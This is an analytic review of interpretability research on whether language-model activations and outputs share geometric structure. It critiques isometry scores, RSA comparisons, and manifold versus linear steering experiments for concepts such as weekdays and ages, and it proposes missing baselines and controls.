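Chords do not add up, so a shared order does not raise their correlation. But chords between random directions have nearly equal lengths in spaces with many dimensions, a weakness that Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues explain in a different context in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. If two vectors of length 1 point in random directions in *n* dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/*n*. When *n* is large, the vectors are therefore nearly at right angles, and the chord between their tips is close to √2 (about 1.41). In 64 dimensions, a typical chord differs from this by only about 6 percent.

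If two unrelated sets of such random points are numbered arbitrarily and joined in order, the chords are all about the same length, and their lengths don't correlate between the sets. The steps between consecutive points are chords too, and therefore nearly equal, so by the formula above the arc scores would be about 0.99 for a loop of seven points and above 0.999 for a row of 24 or 91. Points with no structure can thus produce a very high score for arcs and a very low one for chords, the pattern that looks like evidence for a curved geometry.

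Real activations are less extreme because they do not spread equally over all 64 dimensions. The weekday chords, at 0.89, clearly carry information. But seven evenly spaced points on a flat circle would give 0.99 even with chords, so the bend of a simple circle cannot explain the shortfall. The ring might weave up and down in further dimensions, as Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral 7B, in which case the arc would be the better measure. Or the centroids might be scattered in those dimensions, in which case the spline would add meaningless length. We cannot tell which is true from the gap between the two columns.

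The gap between the arc and chord correlations is widest in a small network that Wurgaft and colleagues trained to predict the next video frame of a car driving out of a valley. For the concept of the car's position, arcs correlate at 0.99 and chords at 0.06. They attribute this to a curve that folds back on itself, so that the wall at one end of the track and the goal at the other are close together in activation space. That explanation is plausible, but the 0.99 is weaker evidence than the corresponding result for the language model. The network outputs images, not probabilities over positions, so they compute those probabilities from the distance between an activation and the average activation for each position, which guarantees some agreement between the two spaces.

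### Checks that would separate order from spacing

Wurgaft and colleagues compare their arc scores only with the chord scores. A better baseline would be the scores that the same procedure gives on data without the structure in question.

One way to test whether the score depends on the order of the calendar is to shuffle the labels the same way in both spaces, so that both curves run, say, from Monday to Friday to Wednesday. If the score stays near 0.99, it does not depend on that order. Shuffling the days only in the activations is less informative. The two curves then pass through the days in different orders and the score falls sharply, but this only confirms that the two spaces share an order, which for letters and ages the experimenters imposed.

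An even stricter test would replace the centroids in one space with random points, kept in the true order and with the same spread in each dimension as the real centroids. This would also replace the rough calculation for 64 dimensions with a proper baseline for this model.

The most direct check correlates only the lengths of the steps between neighbours in the two spaces. In the five-point example, this correlation is −1, while the isometry score is 0.875. Ages have 90 steps, which is enough for a good test, but weekdays have only seven. Two unrelated lists of seven numbers have a correlation above 0.75 or below −0.75 about one time in twenty. The correlation is also mostly noise when the steps hardly vary in length, so one should look at the lengths too.

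*Context Is King* (2026) uses a shuffled baseline without a curve. It tests whether activations take on an order that a prompt imposes on the days of the week, using similarities between the centroids themselves. Of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven days, the imposed order tied with 14 others for the best fit. In 2,000 random reassignments of the labels, few fit as well as the real labels, with p-values of at most 0.005 in one model and 0.008 in another. With only seven points, the p-values could not be much lower. A loop of seven looks the same after any of seven rotations, each with or without a reflection, so 14 of the 5,040 orders, or 0.28 percent, fit a perfect ring equally well.

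The usual p-value for a correlation does not apply to distances, because moving one weekday's centroid changes six of the 21 distances. For this reason, *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026), an audit of models that handle images and text, uses permutations in the style of the Mantel test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels of one table of distances and recomputes the correlation. But *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) found in simulations that the false positive rate of these tests differs from the intended rate when the data are autocorrelated, meaning that nearby points resemble each other. Points along a smooth curve are autocorrelated almost by definition, so a small p-value from such a test would not be conclusive either.

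Not every score along a fitted manifold is high. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) adapts the score to compare arc distances with distances in the concept itself, which here is the time horizon of a text. Gemma2-2B averaged 0.81 across all layers in one of the two prompt conditions. In Pythia-12B, the score fell steadily from layer to layer in both conditions. So the score can reveal a poor match, at least when the comparison is with the concept and not with a second fitted curve.

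### An earlier dispute over baselines

Researchers have already had a similar argument about a different kind of concept geometry. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied hierarchies such as animal and mammal, using over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They worked with unembedding vectors, which a model uses to compute its score for each token. Their theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and that the members of a category form the corners of a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. The Gemma and Llama 3 models seemed to fit these predictions.

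*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran their code on five made-up categories of about a hundred random words each. The nonsense categories were also at right angles and formed simplices. The same was true of joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions. When Golechha and colleagues replaced the trained vectors with random ones, the same shapes appeared. They attribute this to whitening, a preparatory step that rescales the vectors so that they spread equally in all directions. In 2,048 dimensions, this makes almost any two vectors nearly perpendicular.

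One of the original researchers replied under the post, agreed that the experiments had lacked sufficient baselines, and described new ones. In one of these, the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, so that a "mammal" set might contain dog, sandwich and running, and the "animal" set would contain those three plus France and scientist. The right angles remained, because they resulted from the smaller set being part of the larger one, whatever the words meant. The researchers then removed the overlap by estimating the vectors from separate portions of the data, and only the real vectors kept their right angles.

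So the criticism of the original evidence was correct, but part of the claim held up under a better test. The overlap between the sets played the same role in that evidence as the shared order does in the isometry score. A shuffle that preserved the overlap exposed the problem, and estimating the vectors differently removed it.

Later work on hierarchies includes such controls from the start. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) shuffles vectors across the whole vocabulary to test whether the words' meanings matter, and shuffles them only within each small tree of concepts to test whether their arrangement in the tree matters. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decodes a word's parent category with 75 percent accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, but accuracy drops to 0.7 percent when the test words are assigned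 wrong parents from the same set.

### Comparing the two spaces without an order

Another way to avoid the problem is *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which takes a set of items, computes the similarity of every pair in each of two spaces, and correlates the two lists. It resembles the isometry score but uses direct similarities in both spaces instead of arcs along the curves. Neuroscientists use RSA to compare brain activity with behaviour or with models because the two spaces do not need to have the same dimensions.

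In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) applied this method to eight open language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, using 5,000 common English nouns. They measured behaviour with more than 17.5 million trials of two tasks from psychology.

In the forced-choice task, a model is given a cue word and 16 candidates and picks the two most closely related to the cue. For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 words and split them into 313 groups, so that each word was a candidate once per cue, for a total of 12.5 million trials. In the free-association task, the model is given only the cue and writes five words it associates with it. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue, for another 5 million trials.

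Each cue then has a list of how often the model chose each response. Responses that are popular with every cue get less weight, and two cues count as similar if their lists are similar. "Dog" and "cat" can be close even if the model never picks one for the other, as long as it picks the same words for both. This comparison uses only the words the models produced, not their probabilities.

To measure similarity inside the model, they recorded each noun's activation vector at every layer in four kinds of context: 50 sentences from the web (whose vectors they averaged), a question about the word's meaning, and the instructions for each of the two tasks. They subtracted the average vector over all nouns and measured similarity by the cosine between vectors. They then used RSA to compare the two sets of similarities over 500,000 word pairs.

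The table gives the mean correlation with the activations over all models, layers and contexts. FastText and BERT are older language models whose similarities do not depend on the behaviour of the model under study. The consensus is the average similarity inside the other seven models.

| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with the activations |
|---|---|
| Other models' activations (consensus) | 0.74 |
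| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

These figures are much lower than 0.99 but more informative, because the design does not inflate them in the same way. The nouns have no order and nobody drew a curve through them, so no distance is a sum of other distances. The candidates were grouped at random, so the groups gave the model no information about which words belong together. Forced choice also did much better than FastText and BERT, which provide a realistic baseline because any two reasonable maps of English nouns will agree to some extent, for example by placing dogs near cats.

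The match between behaviour and activations depends on the layer, the context and the model, so a single number would hide most of the variation. The correlation with forced choice peaked about 30 percent of the way through the network with the question about meaning and with both sets of task instructions, but at about 72 percent with averaged web sentences. In the early and middle layers, the correlation was 0.47 for the three focused contexts and 0.31 for the web sentences, which probably blur the different senses of a word. Among the models, the mean correlation ranged from 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions to 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B with web sentences.

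The two spaces also agree less closely on a word's nearest neighbours. On average, only one of a word's five nearest neighbours in activation space was also among its five nearest in forced choice, though this is far more than the roughly one in a thousand expected by chance.

Free association did worse than forced choice, which Schiekiera and colleagues attribute to the data it produces. A model gave only about 22 different words per cue over all 126 runs, and two cues often shared few or none. Their similarity is then near zero whether the cues are distantly related or unrelated. Forced choice tests every word against every cue, including words the model would never produce unprompted. Its advantage was largest for abstract nouns and smallest for concrete ones such as foods.

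Because the consensus of other models predicts a model's activations well, forced choice might reflect only what all the models share. To test this, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression on pairs made from 80 percent of the words and used it to predict the activation similarities among the remaining 20 percent. With FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors, the regression explained 56.9 percent of the variance on average. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7 percent, and almost all of the gain came from forced choice. The gain was sometimes much larger, such as 16 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B with web sentences. The gain nearly vanished when they did not subtract the average vector first, falling to 0.4 points for forced choice.

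So a model's choices contain information about its own activations that the other models' choices lack, but on average not much. The choices are still highly distinctive. A classifier given only the forced-choice similarities of a single cue identified which of the eight models produced them 99.96 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for free association and 12.5 percent for guessing. This is compatible with the small gain in the regression, since models can have very recognisable habits of choice that are only weakly related to the layout of their activations.

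Compared with the isometry scores, this is better evidence that behaviour and activations share structure in general, but it is not evidence about whether weekdays or ages lie along matching curves. Schiekiera and colleagues note that their results are correlational and suggest changing or removing specific activations to check whether the model's choices shift as predicted.

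## From activations to outputs: steering along the fitted curve

To test the causal claim, Wurgaft and colleagues changed the model's activations as it ran and measured the effect on its answers. For weekdays, months, letters and ages, moving an activation along the activation manifold kept the outputs close to the behaviour manifold, while moving it in a straight line between the same two centroids took them further from it.

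### One steering run, step by step

To steer from Monday to Friday, Wurgaft and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They take the Monday and Friday centroids at layer 28 as the ends of a path and mark 50 evenly spaced waypoints along it.
2. They draw 16 weekday questions at random. The correct answers vary, and the same 16 questions serve for every pair of days.
3. The model processes one of the questions up to layer 28. At the last token, they overwrite the activation with a waypoint.
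4. The remaining layers run as usual and turn the altered activation into next-token probabilities.
5. They repeat this for every waypoint and question, then average the 16 output distributions at each waypoint.

The result is a path of 50 average outputs. Seven days make 42 ordered pairs, so the weekday experiment takes 33,600 runs per method. Experiments on concepts with more values use 50 randomly sampled pairs.

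The two methods differ in how they choose the waypoints. If *t* runs from 0 to 1, *c* stands for a centroid and *u* for its intrinsic coordinate, the paths are

linear steering: π(*t*) = (1 − *t*) · *c*(Monday) + *t* · *c*(Friday)

manifold steering: π(*t*) = *s*( (1 − *t*) · *u*(Monday) + *t* · *u*(Friday) ),

where *s* is the fitted spline, which turns a coordinate into a point in activation space. Linear steering averages the activations themselves. Manifold steering averages their coordinates and then looks up the corresponding point on the curve. Halfway along, the linear path is at the average of the Monday and Friday activations, while a curve with evenly spaced days is at Wednesday.

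Because the 16 questions have different answers, the procedure also tests whether the waypoint overrides the question. The intervention doesn't change the earlier tokens, and the last few layers can still draw on them, so the original answer could still affect the output. However, averaging over the questions could make abrupt changes look gradual, if the output switched from Monday to Tuesday at a slightly different waypoint for each question.

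### Monday to Friday by curve and by line

In Goodfire's demonstration of this example, manifold steering shifts the probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and finally Friday. This order is partly expected, because the curve passes through the centroids of the days in between. With linear steering, probability skips those days and jumps from Monday to Friday, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the midpoint, tokens that are not weekdays sometimes become more likely than any single day.

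Monday to Friday is a slightly unfair example. The demonstration goes through the middle of the week, which takes four steps, but going through the weekend takes only three. On a flat, evenly spaced ring, the straight line from Monday to Friday passes the centre on the weekend side, so we have no reason to expect it to come near Wednesday.

Both the jump and the stray tokens can arise if each token's score changes at a constant rate along the straight line. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so at the midpoint each token's probability is proportional to √(*pᵢqᵢ*), where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are its probabilities at the two ends. For example, suppose the weekdays have 74 percent of the probability at each end, in the proportions of the earlier idealised model, and the other 26 percent goes to the same non-weekday tokens at both ends. At the midpoint, Monday and Friday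 then have 12 percent each, Wednesday has 1 percent, and the non-weekday tokens have 64 percent.

In this example, the scores of the non-weekday tokens never change. Their share of the probability grows because Monday's score falls a long way before Friday's rises enough to replace it. Wednesday stays unlikely because it is unlikely at both ends. So a jump along the straight line does not by itself show that the model represents the week as a curve.

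### Scoring how natural a path is

To compare the methods across many pairs, Wurgaft and colleagues need a number for how far a path's outputs stray from those the model produces without interference. They use the *Bhattacharyya distance*, which for two distributions *p* and *q* is

D(*p*, *q*) = −ln Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*) = −ln(1 − *d*²),

where *d* is the Hellinger distance. The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, which gives a distance of 0. As the overlap shrinks towards 0, the distance grows without limit. In the idealised model, the Monday and Tuesday outputs have an overlap of 0.423, so the distance between them is 0.86.

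For each steered output, they find the nearest point on the behaviour manifold and take the distance to it. The *naturalness energy* of a path is the sum of these distances over its 50 waypoints,

E = Σₖ minₛ D(*pₖ*, *qₛ*),

where *pₖ* is the output at waypoint *k* and *qₛ* ranges over the points of the behaviour manifold. They compute this for every question, average over the 16 questions, and then average over the pairs. Lower energy means more natural outputs.

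| Concept domain | Manifold steering | Linear steering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 1.09 ± 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 ± 0.07 | 6.95 ± 0.27 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 ± 0.09 | 13.49 ± 0.29 | 2.6 |

The ranges are standard errors over the pairs, and all four differences are significant at p < 0.001. The weekday errors are probably too small, because the path from Friday to Tuesday uses the same waypoints and questions as the reverse path. The 42 pairs therefore contain only 21 different paths. Correcting for this would widen the errors by a factor of about 1.4, which is not nearly enough to account for the difference.

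The ratios are similar for all four concepts, but the deviations differ in size. For weekdays, linear steering's total of 0.93 averages 0.019 per waypoint, which is an overlap of about 0.98 with the nearest natural output. The midpoint in the calculation above would be roughly 0.2 from the behaviour manifold, so four or five waypoints like it would account for the entire 0.93. Linear steering between weekdays must therefore stay close to natural outputs most of the way, and the incoherent stretches must be short, mild or limited to some pairs. Linear steering departs much further from natural outputs for ages, where the average distance is 0.27 per waypoint and the overlap is about 0.76.

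Some of the energy would be present even without steering, because the behaviour manifold runs through averages and the outputs for individual questions scatter around them. Wurgaft and colleagues compare manifold steering's energy of 0.34 only with that of linear steering. Computing the same distances for unsteered outputs would show how much of the 0.34 is due to this scatter.

The energy also does not measure whether the outputs change, or in which direction. It would be close to zero if an intervention had no effect and the model kept giving the same natural answer at all 50 waypoints. It would be just as low if the outputs ran through the week backwards. A low energy supports the claim about movement only together with evidence that the outputs advance from the first day to the last. Wurgaft and colleagues provide that evidence by plotting the output probabilities along example paths.

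They also steered the small video network described earlier, moving its internal vector from one car position to another in 20 steps and looking at the frames it produced. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination. These are examples rather than statistics, but the images are more convincing than the network's isometry score because they do not depend on the probabilities the experimenters constructed for this network.

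### How much of the activation each method replaces

The two methods differ in more than the shape of their paths. In the language model, manifold steering overwrites only the 64 principal components in which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve. If *h* is the prompt's own activation and *P* is the projection that turns its 4,096 numbers into 64 components, the model continues with

*h*′ = *h* + *P*ᵀ(π − *Ph*),

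so everything outside those components stays as it was. Linear steering replaces all 4,096 numbers with the waypoint. This choice of what to overwrite and what to keep is the *injection rule*, and because it changes along with the path, it is a confound. Linear steering's higher energy could come from the straight line, or from deleting information that manifold steering preserves.

How serious this is depends on how much the activations differ outside the 64 components. For weekdays they do not differ there at all, because 64 components capture all the variation among 49 prompts. The centroids are averages of these activations, and every waypoint on either path is a weighted sum of centroids with weights that add up to one, so they all have the same values in those dimensions too. Overwriting those dimensions therefore changes nothing, and the two injection rules produce the same activation.

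The same reasoning applies to the 48 letter prompts. The 84 month prompts can vary along at most 83 directions, so at most 19 lie outside the components, and those have the least variation. Only the 909 age prompts leave room for a substantial difference. This assumes that the PCA and the steering used the same prompts, as Wurgaft and colleagues describe. If so, the confound cannot explain the weekday and letter results. It could still affect the age result, but if the injection rule were producing manifold steering's advantage, one would expect the advantage to be largest for ages, and it is smallest there.

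The problem is also absent in the video network, but for a different reason. The network's internal vector has only 64 numbers and the curve runs through all 64 dimensions, so both methods replace the whole vector.

### The same rule for both paths

Oozeer and colleagues also compared the straight line with the spline, using both as baselines for their own method. In both cases, they overwrote only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Their setup was otherwise similar, with 50 waypoints and 16 prompts, except that they describe the model as instruction-tuned rather than base. They tested 21 pairs of weekdays and 50 pairs for each of the other concepts.

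| Concept domain | Energy, linear | Energy, spline | Waypoints with a top token from the concept, linear | Same, spline | Target is the top token at the end, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 4.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 12.5% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 79.0% | 80.8% | 42% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 40.7% | 47.6% | 100% |

The energies of the two methods are almost the same, and for months and ages the spline's is slightly higher. Alone, they suggest that the curve has no advantage once the injection rule is the same, but the other columns show that the weekday interventions mostly failed. At more than 95 percent of the waypoints, the model's most likely token was not a weekday. Even at the end of the path, where the activation should have been at the target day's centroid, the target was the top token for only 6 of the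 21 pairs and had an average probability of 0.049.

The last column has a single figure for both methods because both paths end at the same centroid, where the same injection rule puts the same activation into the model. The failure at the end therefore does not depend on whether the path was straight or curved. If placing an activation at the Friday centroid does not make the model output "Friday", comparing routes to that centroid cannot show which geometry controls the output. This is why the weekday comparison neither confirms nor refutes the original result.

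Oozeer and colleagues similarly argue that the baselines look natural by the energy score because they mostly fail to steer and so stay close to the distribution they started from. The score is a poor measure of steering success. Both methods have lower energy on weekdays than on ages, yet they fail to produce a weekday far more often than they fail to produce an age.

The results for months and ages are more informative because the target was always the top token at the end of the path. Even then, its probability was only 0.13 for months and 0.14 for ages, and for most of the path the top token was not a month or an age. The spline had no advantage in energy in these partly successful runs, which is some evidence against the idea that curved paths always give more natural outputs.

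However, paths with similar energies can produce very different behaviour. For ages, Oozeer and colleagues also measured the total Hellinger distance that the outputs travelled, which was 0.54 for the straight line and 8.1 for the spline. The spline's path made the model name 95 percent of the ages between start and target at some point. A path through dozens of ages in order should be long, because each step adds to the total, although Oozeer and colleagues interpret the 8.1 as overshooting because no two distributions can be more than 1 apart. The ordered transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues describe therefore seem to occur for ages under the shared injection rule, but without the improvement in energy.

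### Why the same spline worked in one study and not in the other

Wurgaft and colleagues also used the 64-component rule, and steering along their spline moved the model smoothly from day to day. The rule alone therefore cannot explain why Oozeer and colleagues' weekday interventions failed. Oozeer and colleagues attribute the failure to the roughly 4,032 dimensions outside the components, which keep their values from the original prompt.

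This makes sense because Oozeer and colleagues used paraphrases, whereas the original weekday prompts all have the same wording. Their components had to cover differences in wording as well as in the answer, and may have missed some of what distinguishes Friday from Monday. The model would then receive an activation that is partly Friday's and partly that of the original prompt's answer.

A more mundane explanation may be a mismatch in how components are measured. PCA normally measures them from the average activation, but the injection formula subtracts the prompt's components measured from zero. If the waypoints were measured from the average, every injection would also remove the average activation's contribution to the 64 dimensions, giving the model an activation unlike any it normally produces. Injecting a prompt's own components back into it would test this, since the output should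 not change.

Two results show that steering can work when the intervention is not confined to 64 components. In the same instruction-tuned model, Oozeer and colleagues' own method, which learns its paths from outputs and replaces the whole activation, made the target the top token for 76 percent of weekday pairs. In the base model, Gupta and colleagues steered along the weekday spline in all 4,096 dimensions. They used a third injection rule, which adds a shift to the prompt's own activation *a*:

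*x* = *a* + *s*(*u*) − *c*,

where *c* is the centroid of the prompt's own day. At the position where the answer belongs, this never produced the intended day before layer 18, but the success rate rose to 0.83 by layer 31. They did not compare the curve with a straight line, so their result supports the claim that activations along the spline can control the answer, but not the claim that the spline does so better.

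### Why the energy scales differ

The two studies report very different energies for linear steering between weekdays, 0.93 in one and 0.1014 in the other. Most of this kind of difference comes from how they combine the waypoints. Both studies write the energy as an integral over a path of length 1, which amounts to an average, but Wurgaft and colleagues specify in their appendix that they add up the distances at the 50 waypoints. Their scores are plausible only as sums. If 13.49, the linear score for ages, were an average, the steered outputs would typically have an overlap of about one in a million with the nearest natural output, even though both include a bin for all other tokens.

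Oozeer and colleagues appear to report an average. If 0.1014 were a sum over 50 waypoints, the overlap with natural outputs would be about 0.998, which is hard to believe when almost none of the top tokens are weekdays. Dividing the original scores by 50 puts both studies on the same scale:

| Concept domain | Wurgaft and colleagues, manifold | Wurgaft and colleagues, linear | Oozeer and colleagues, spline | Oozeer and colleagues, linear |
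|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Months | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| Letters | 0.048 | 0.139 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Ages | 0.104 | 0.270 | 0.208 | 0.188 |

The two studies' energies still differ by more than a constant factor. For linear steering, the second study's energy is about five times the first's for weekdays and about a fifth of the first's for letters. Each study measured distance from its own behaviour manifold, fitted to the outputs of its own model and prompts, so the energies are only meaningful for comparing methods within a study.

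### The missing control

A clean test would combine every path with every injection rule, using the same model and prompts throughout. The table shows which of these combinations the three studies ran.

| Injection rule | Straight line | Spline |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 64 components, keep the rest | Oozeer and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues; Oozeer and colleagues |
| Replace the whole activation | Wurgaft and colleagues | Nobody |
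| Add a shift to the prompt's activation | Nobody | Gupta and colleagues |

The most important missing experiment is a comparison of the straight line and the spline in which both replace the whole activation. Oozeer and colleagues name this as one of the most direct follow-ups to their work. The two methods would then differ only in their path, so the leftover dimensions could not explain a failure. On the original weekday and letter prompts, the experiment should reproduce the published gap, because the two injection rules coincide there. It would be most informative on prompts with varied wording and on ages, where the leftover dimensions can matter.

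Before comparing the routes, the experiment should confirm that the endpoints work. Replacing an activation with the Friday centroid should make "Friday" the most likely answer for most prompts. The experiment should also report how far the outputs move towards the target, since a method that leaves them unchanged would score well on energy alone.

Engineers who steer models usually add a vector to whatever activation the prompt produces, which preserves the rest of the context. None of the three studies compared a straight shift of this kind with a curved one (bottom row of the table), so whether manifold steering works better than the most common form of linear steering remains untested for these concepts.

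## From outputs to activations: optimising for a behavioural path

The steering experiments start from a path through activation space and measure the outputs it causes. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a sequence of outputs along the behaviour manifold, searched for activations that would make the model produce it, and checked whether those activations lay near the activation manifold. For all four concepts, the activations were closer to the activation manifold than a straight line is. But many different activations can lead to the same output, so the result also depends on the search method.

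### The search for a pullback path

To find the *pullback path* from Thursday to Sunday, Wurgaft and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They mark 20 evenly spaced points on the behaviour manifold between the Thursday and Sunday centroids. Each point is a target, a list of eight probabilities that the model should produce.
2. They describe the activation path as a cubic spline through 10 control points. Each control point has 32 adjustable numbers, its values on the first 32 principal components, so the whole path has 320.
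3. They start with the control points evenly spaced on the straight line between the two activation centroids.
4. They inject 20 points of the path into the model at layer 28, using questions whose correct answer is Thursday. They overwrite only the 32 components and keep the rest of each question's activation.
5. They compare the outputs with the targets, adjust the 320 numbers to reduce the mismatch, and repeat until progress stalls.

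The mismatch is the squared Hellinger distance, averaged over the questions and added up over the path:

loss = Σₖ (1/*N*) Σₙ d(*pₖₙ*, *qₖ*)²,

where *qₖ* is target number *k* and *pₖₙ* is the output for question *n* at that point of the path. The adjustments come from L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that works out each step from the gradient of the loss and the gradients of recent steps. It runs for at most 50 rounds and stops earlier if a round changes the loss by less than 0.1 percent.

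For months, letters and ages, but not weekdays, the loss also includes a small penalty on the length of the activation vectors. The penalty grows when a vector on the path is longer or shorter than expected from the lengths of the two centroids. Wurgaft and colleagues added it to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin".

### How closely the path follows the activation manifold

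They score the result with a version of *R*², a common measure of fit. If πₖ is a point on the pullback path, *mₖ* the nearest point on the manifold steering path between the same centroids, and π̄ the average of all the πₖ, then

*R*² = 1 − Σₖ ‖πₖ − *mₖ*‖² / Σₖ ‖πₖ − π̄‖².

The score is 1 if the pullback path lies exactly on the manifold path, and 0 if its squared distances from the manifold path add up to as much as its own spread. It uses only the directions that account for 99 percent of the variation along the manifold path. For comparison, the straight line between the two centroids is scored in the same way.

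| Concept domain | Pullback path | Straight line | Share of the line's shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.07 | 60% |
| Months | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 63% |
| Letters | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 71% |
| Ages | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 30% |

The ranges are standard errors over pairs, and all four differences are significant at p < 0.001. The last column shows how much of the gap between the line's score and a perfect score the pullback path closes. For weekdays, this is (0.77 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or 60 percent.

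A straight line can score well when the curve hardly bends between two centroids. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a flat circle, a line sampled at 20 points would score 0.93 between neighbouring days, 0.70 between days two steps apart and 0.31 between days three steps apart. The averages in the table mix easy pairs with hard ones. Separate scores for each number of steps would show whether the pullback path does better on long routes, where a straight line follows the curve less closely.

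The low score for ages may have a technical cause. Between ages 36 and 91, one of the pairs that Wurgaft and colleagues plot, the fitted curve passes through 54 other centroids and can bend at each of them. A spline with 10 control points cannot follow that many bends, and 20 targets skip most of the ages in between. Repeating the optimisation with more control points and targets would show whether the link between outputs and activations is really weaker for ages.

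### Three ways to measure length in activation space

Wurgaft and colleagues describe linear, manifold and pullback steering as shortest paths under three different metrics. A metric assigns a matrix *G*(*h*) to every activation *h*, and a small step δ from *h* then has the squared length

δᵀ *G*(*h*) δ.

The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps.

The *flat metric* is the identity matrix, *G* = *I*. It gives ordinary Euclidean length, and its shortest paths are straight lines.

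The *density metric* is *G* = *I* / (α *p*(*h*) + β), where *p*(*h*) is the density of natural activations around *h*, and α and β are positive constants. Under this metric, steps are shorter where natural activations are common and longer where they are rare, so the shortest path tends to pass through well-populated regions. Wurgaft and colleagues identify manifold steering with this metric, but their spline depends only on the centroids, not on an estimate of density, so it can differ from the metric's shortest path. If the arcs between weekdays are empty, as Gupta and colleagues found at the position where the model reads a day, the metric gives the arc from Monday to Tuesday no advantage over the straight line. A path from Monday to Wednesday through Tuesday's cluster would still be shorter than one that bypasses it.

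The *pullback metric* measures a step by how much it changes the output. Let *F*(*h*) be the list of square roots of the output probabilities that result from activation *h*. For a small step,

*F*(*h* + δ) ≈ *F*(*h*) + *J*δ,

where *J* is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which output *i* changes with activation number *j*. The output therefore moves by *J*δ, and the squared length of this movement is

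‖*J*δ‖² = δᵀ *J*ᵀ*J* δ.

Setting *G* = *J*ᵀ*J* makes the length of a step in activation space equal to the distance it causes the output to move in output space, measured as √2 times the Hellinger distance. Wurgaft and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity, ε*I*, because *J*ᵀ*J* alone gives some steps a length of zero.

The search for a pullback path fits 20 targets along the behaviour manifold rather than minimising this length directly, so the outputs have to pass through the days in between. Minimising the length over all possible outputs would give the most direct path from Monday to Friday, in which Monday's probability falls as Friday's rises and the other days stay unlikely.

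A metric describes very small steps, but there is evidence that pullback lengths remain informative for larger ones. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) pulled the Fisher metric back to the vectors that represent the words of a prompt. They replaced single tokens in messages to a bank's chatbot and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the pullback length of the straight line between two versions of a message had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the change in output, compared with 0.21 for Euclidean distance.

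*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a metric for steering. It pulls the Fisher metric back to a middle layer, giving a metric *G*, and computes the step that changes one property by a set amount while disturbing the output as little as possible. If *q* is the direction in which the property increases fastest, the best step points along *G*⁻¹*q* instead of *q* (with a substitute for the inverse where *G* has none). The experiments changed verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. At early and middle layers, the median disturbance to unrelated predictions was 1.8 to 3.6 times as large with other methods. About three quarters of the way through the networks, the advantage over a flat metric was no longer significant. *FishBack* doesn't use an activation manifold, so successful steering with a pullback metric is not in itself evidence that activations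 and outputs share a shape.

### Directions that do not affect the output

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, *a* and *b*, and the outputs depend only on *a*. The centroids are (0, 0) for Monday, (1, 1) for Tuesday and (2, 0) for Wednesday, so the activation manifold is an arch. The Jacobian's column for *b* is all zeros, and

*J*ᵀ*J* = diag(*s*², 0),

where *s* is the rate at which the output moves as *a* changes. Every step along *b* has length zero.

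To make the model output Tuesday's distribution, *a* has to be 1, but *b* can be anything, so (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 100) work equally well. A search that starts on the straight line from Monday to Wednesday has *b* = 0 throughout, and matching the outputs doesn't require changing it. The search would match every target perfectly without coming near (1, 1), and the outputs could not show that the natural activations form an arch. Adding ε*I* makes the shortest path unique, but that path is the straight line.

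Language models are in a similar position, but with far more dimensions. The eight output probabilities for weekdays add up to one, so only seven can vary independently, and *J*ᵀ*J* has a rank of at most 7. To a first approximation, at least 4,089 of the 4,096 directions in activation space leave the weekday probabilities unchanged. Within the 32 components of the search, at least 25 directions are free in this sense for weekdays, 20 for months and 8 for letters. None are guaranteed for ages, which have 92 probabilities.

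These counts apply to one question at a time. Wurgaft and colleagues optimise over several questions with the same answer, and the model may respond to the same change slightly differently in each, which would narrow the choice. The share of the shortfall removed rises from weekdays to months to letters, as expected if the outputs guide the search and more outputs guide it better. But the differences are small, and ages don't fit the pattern.

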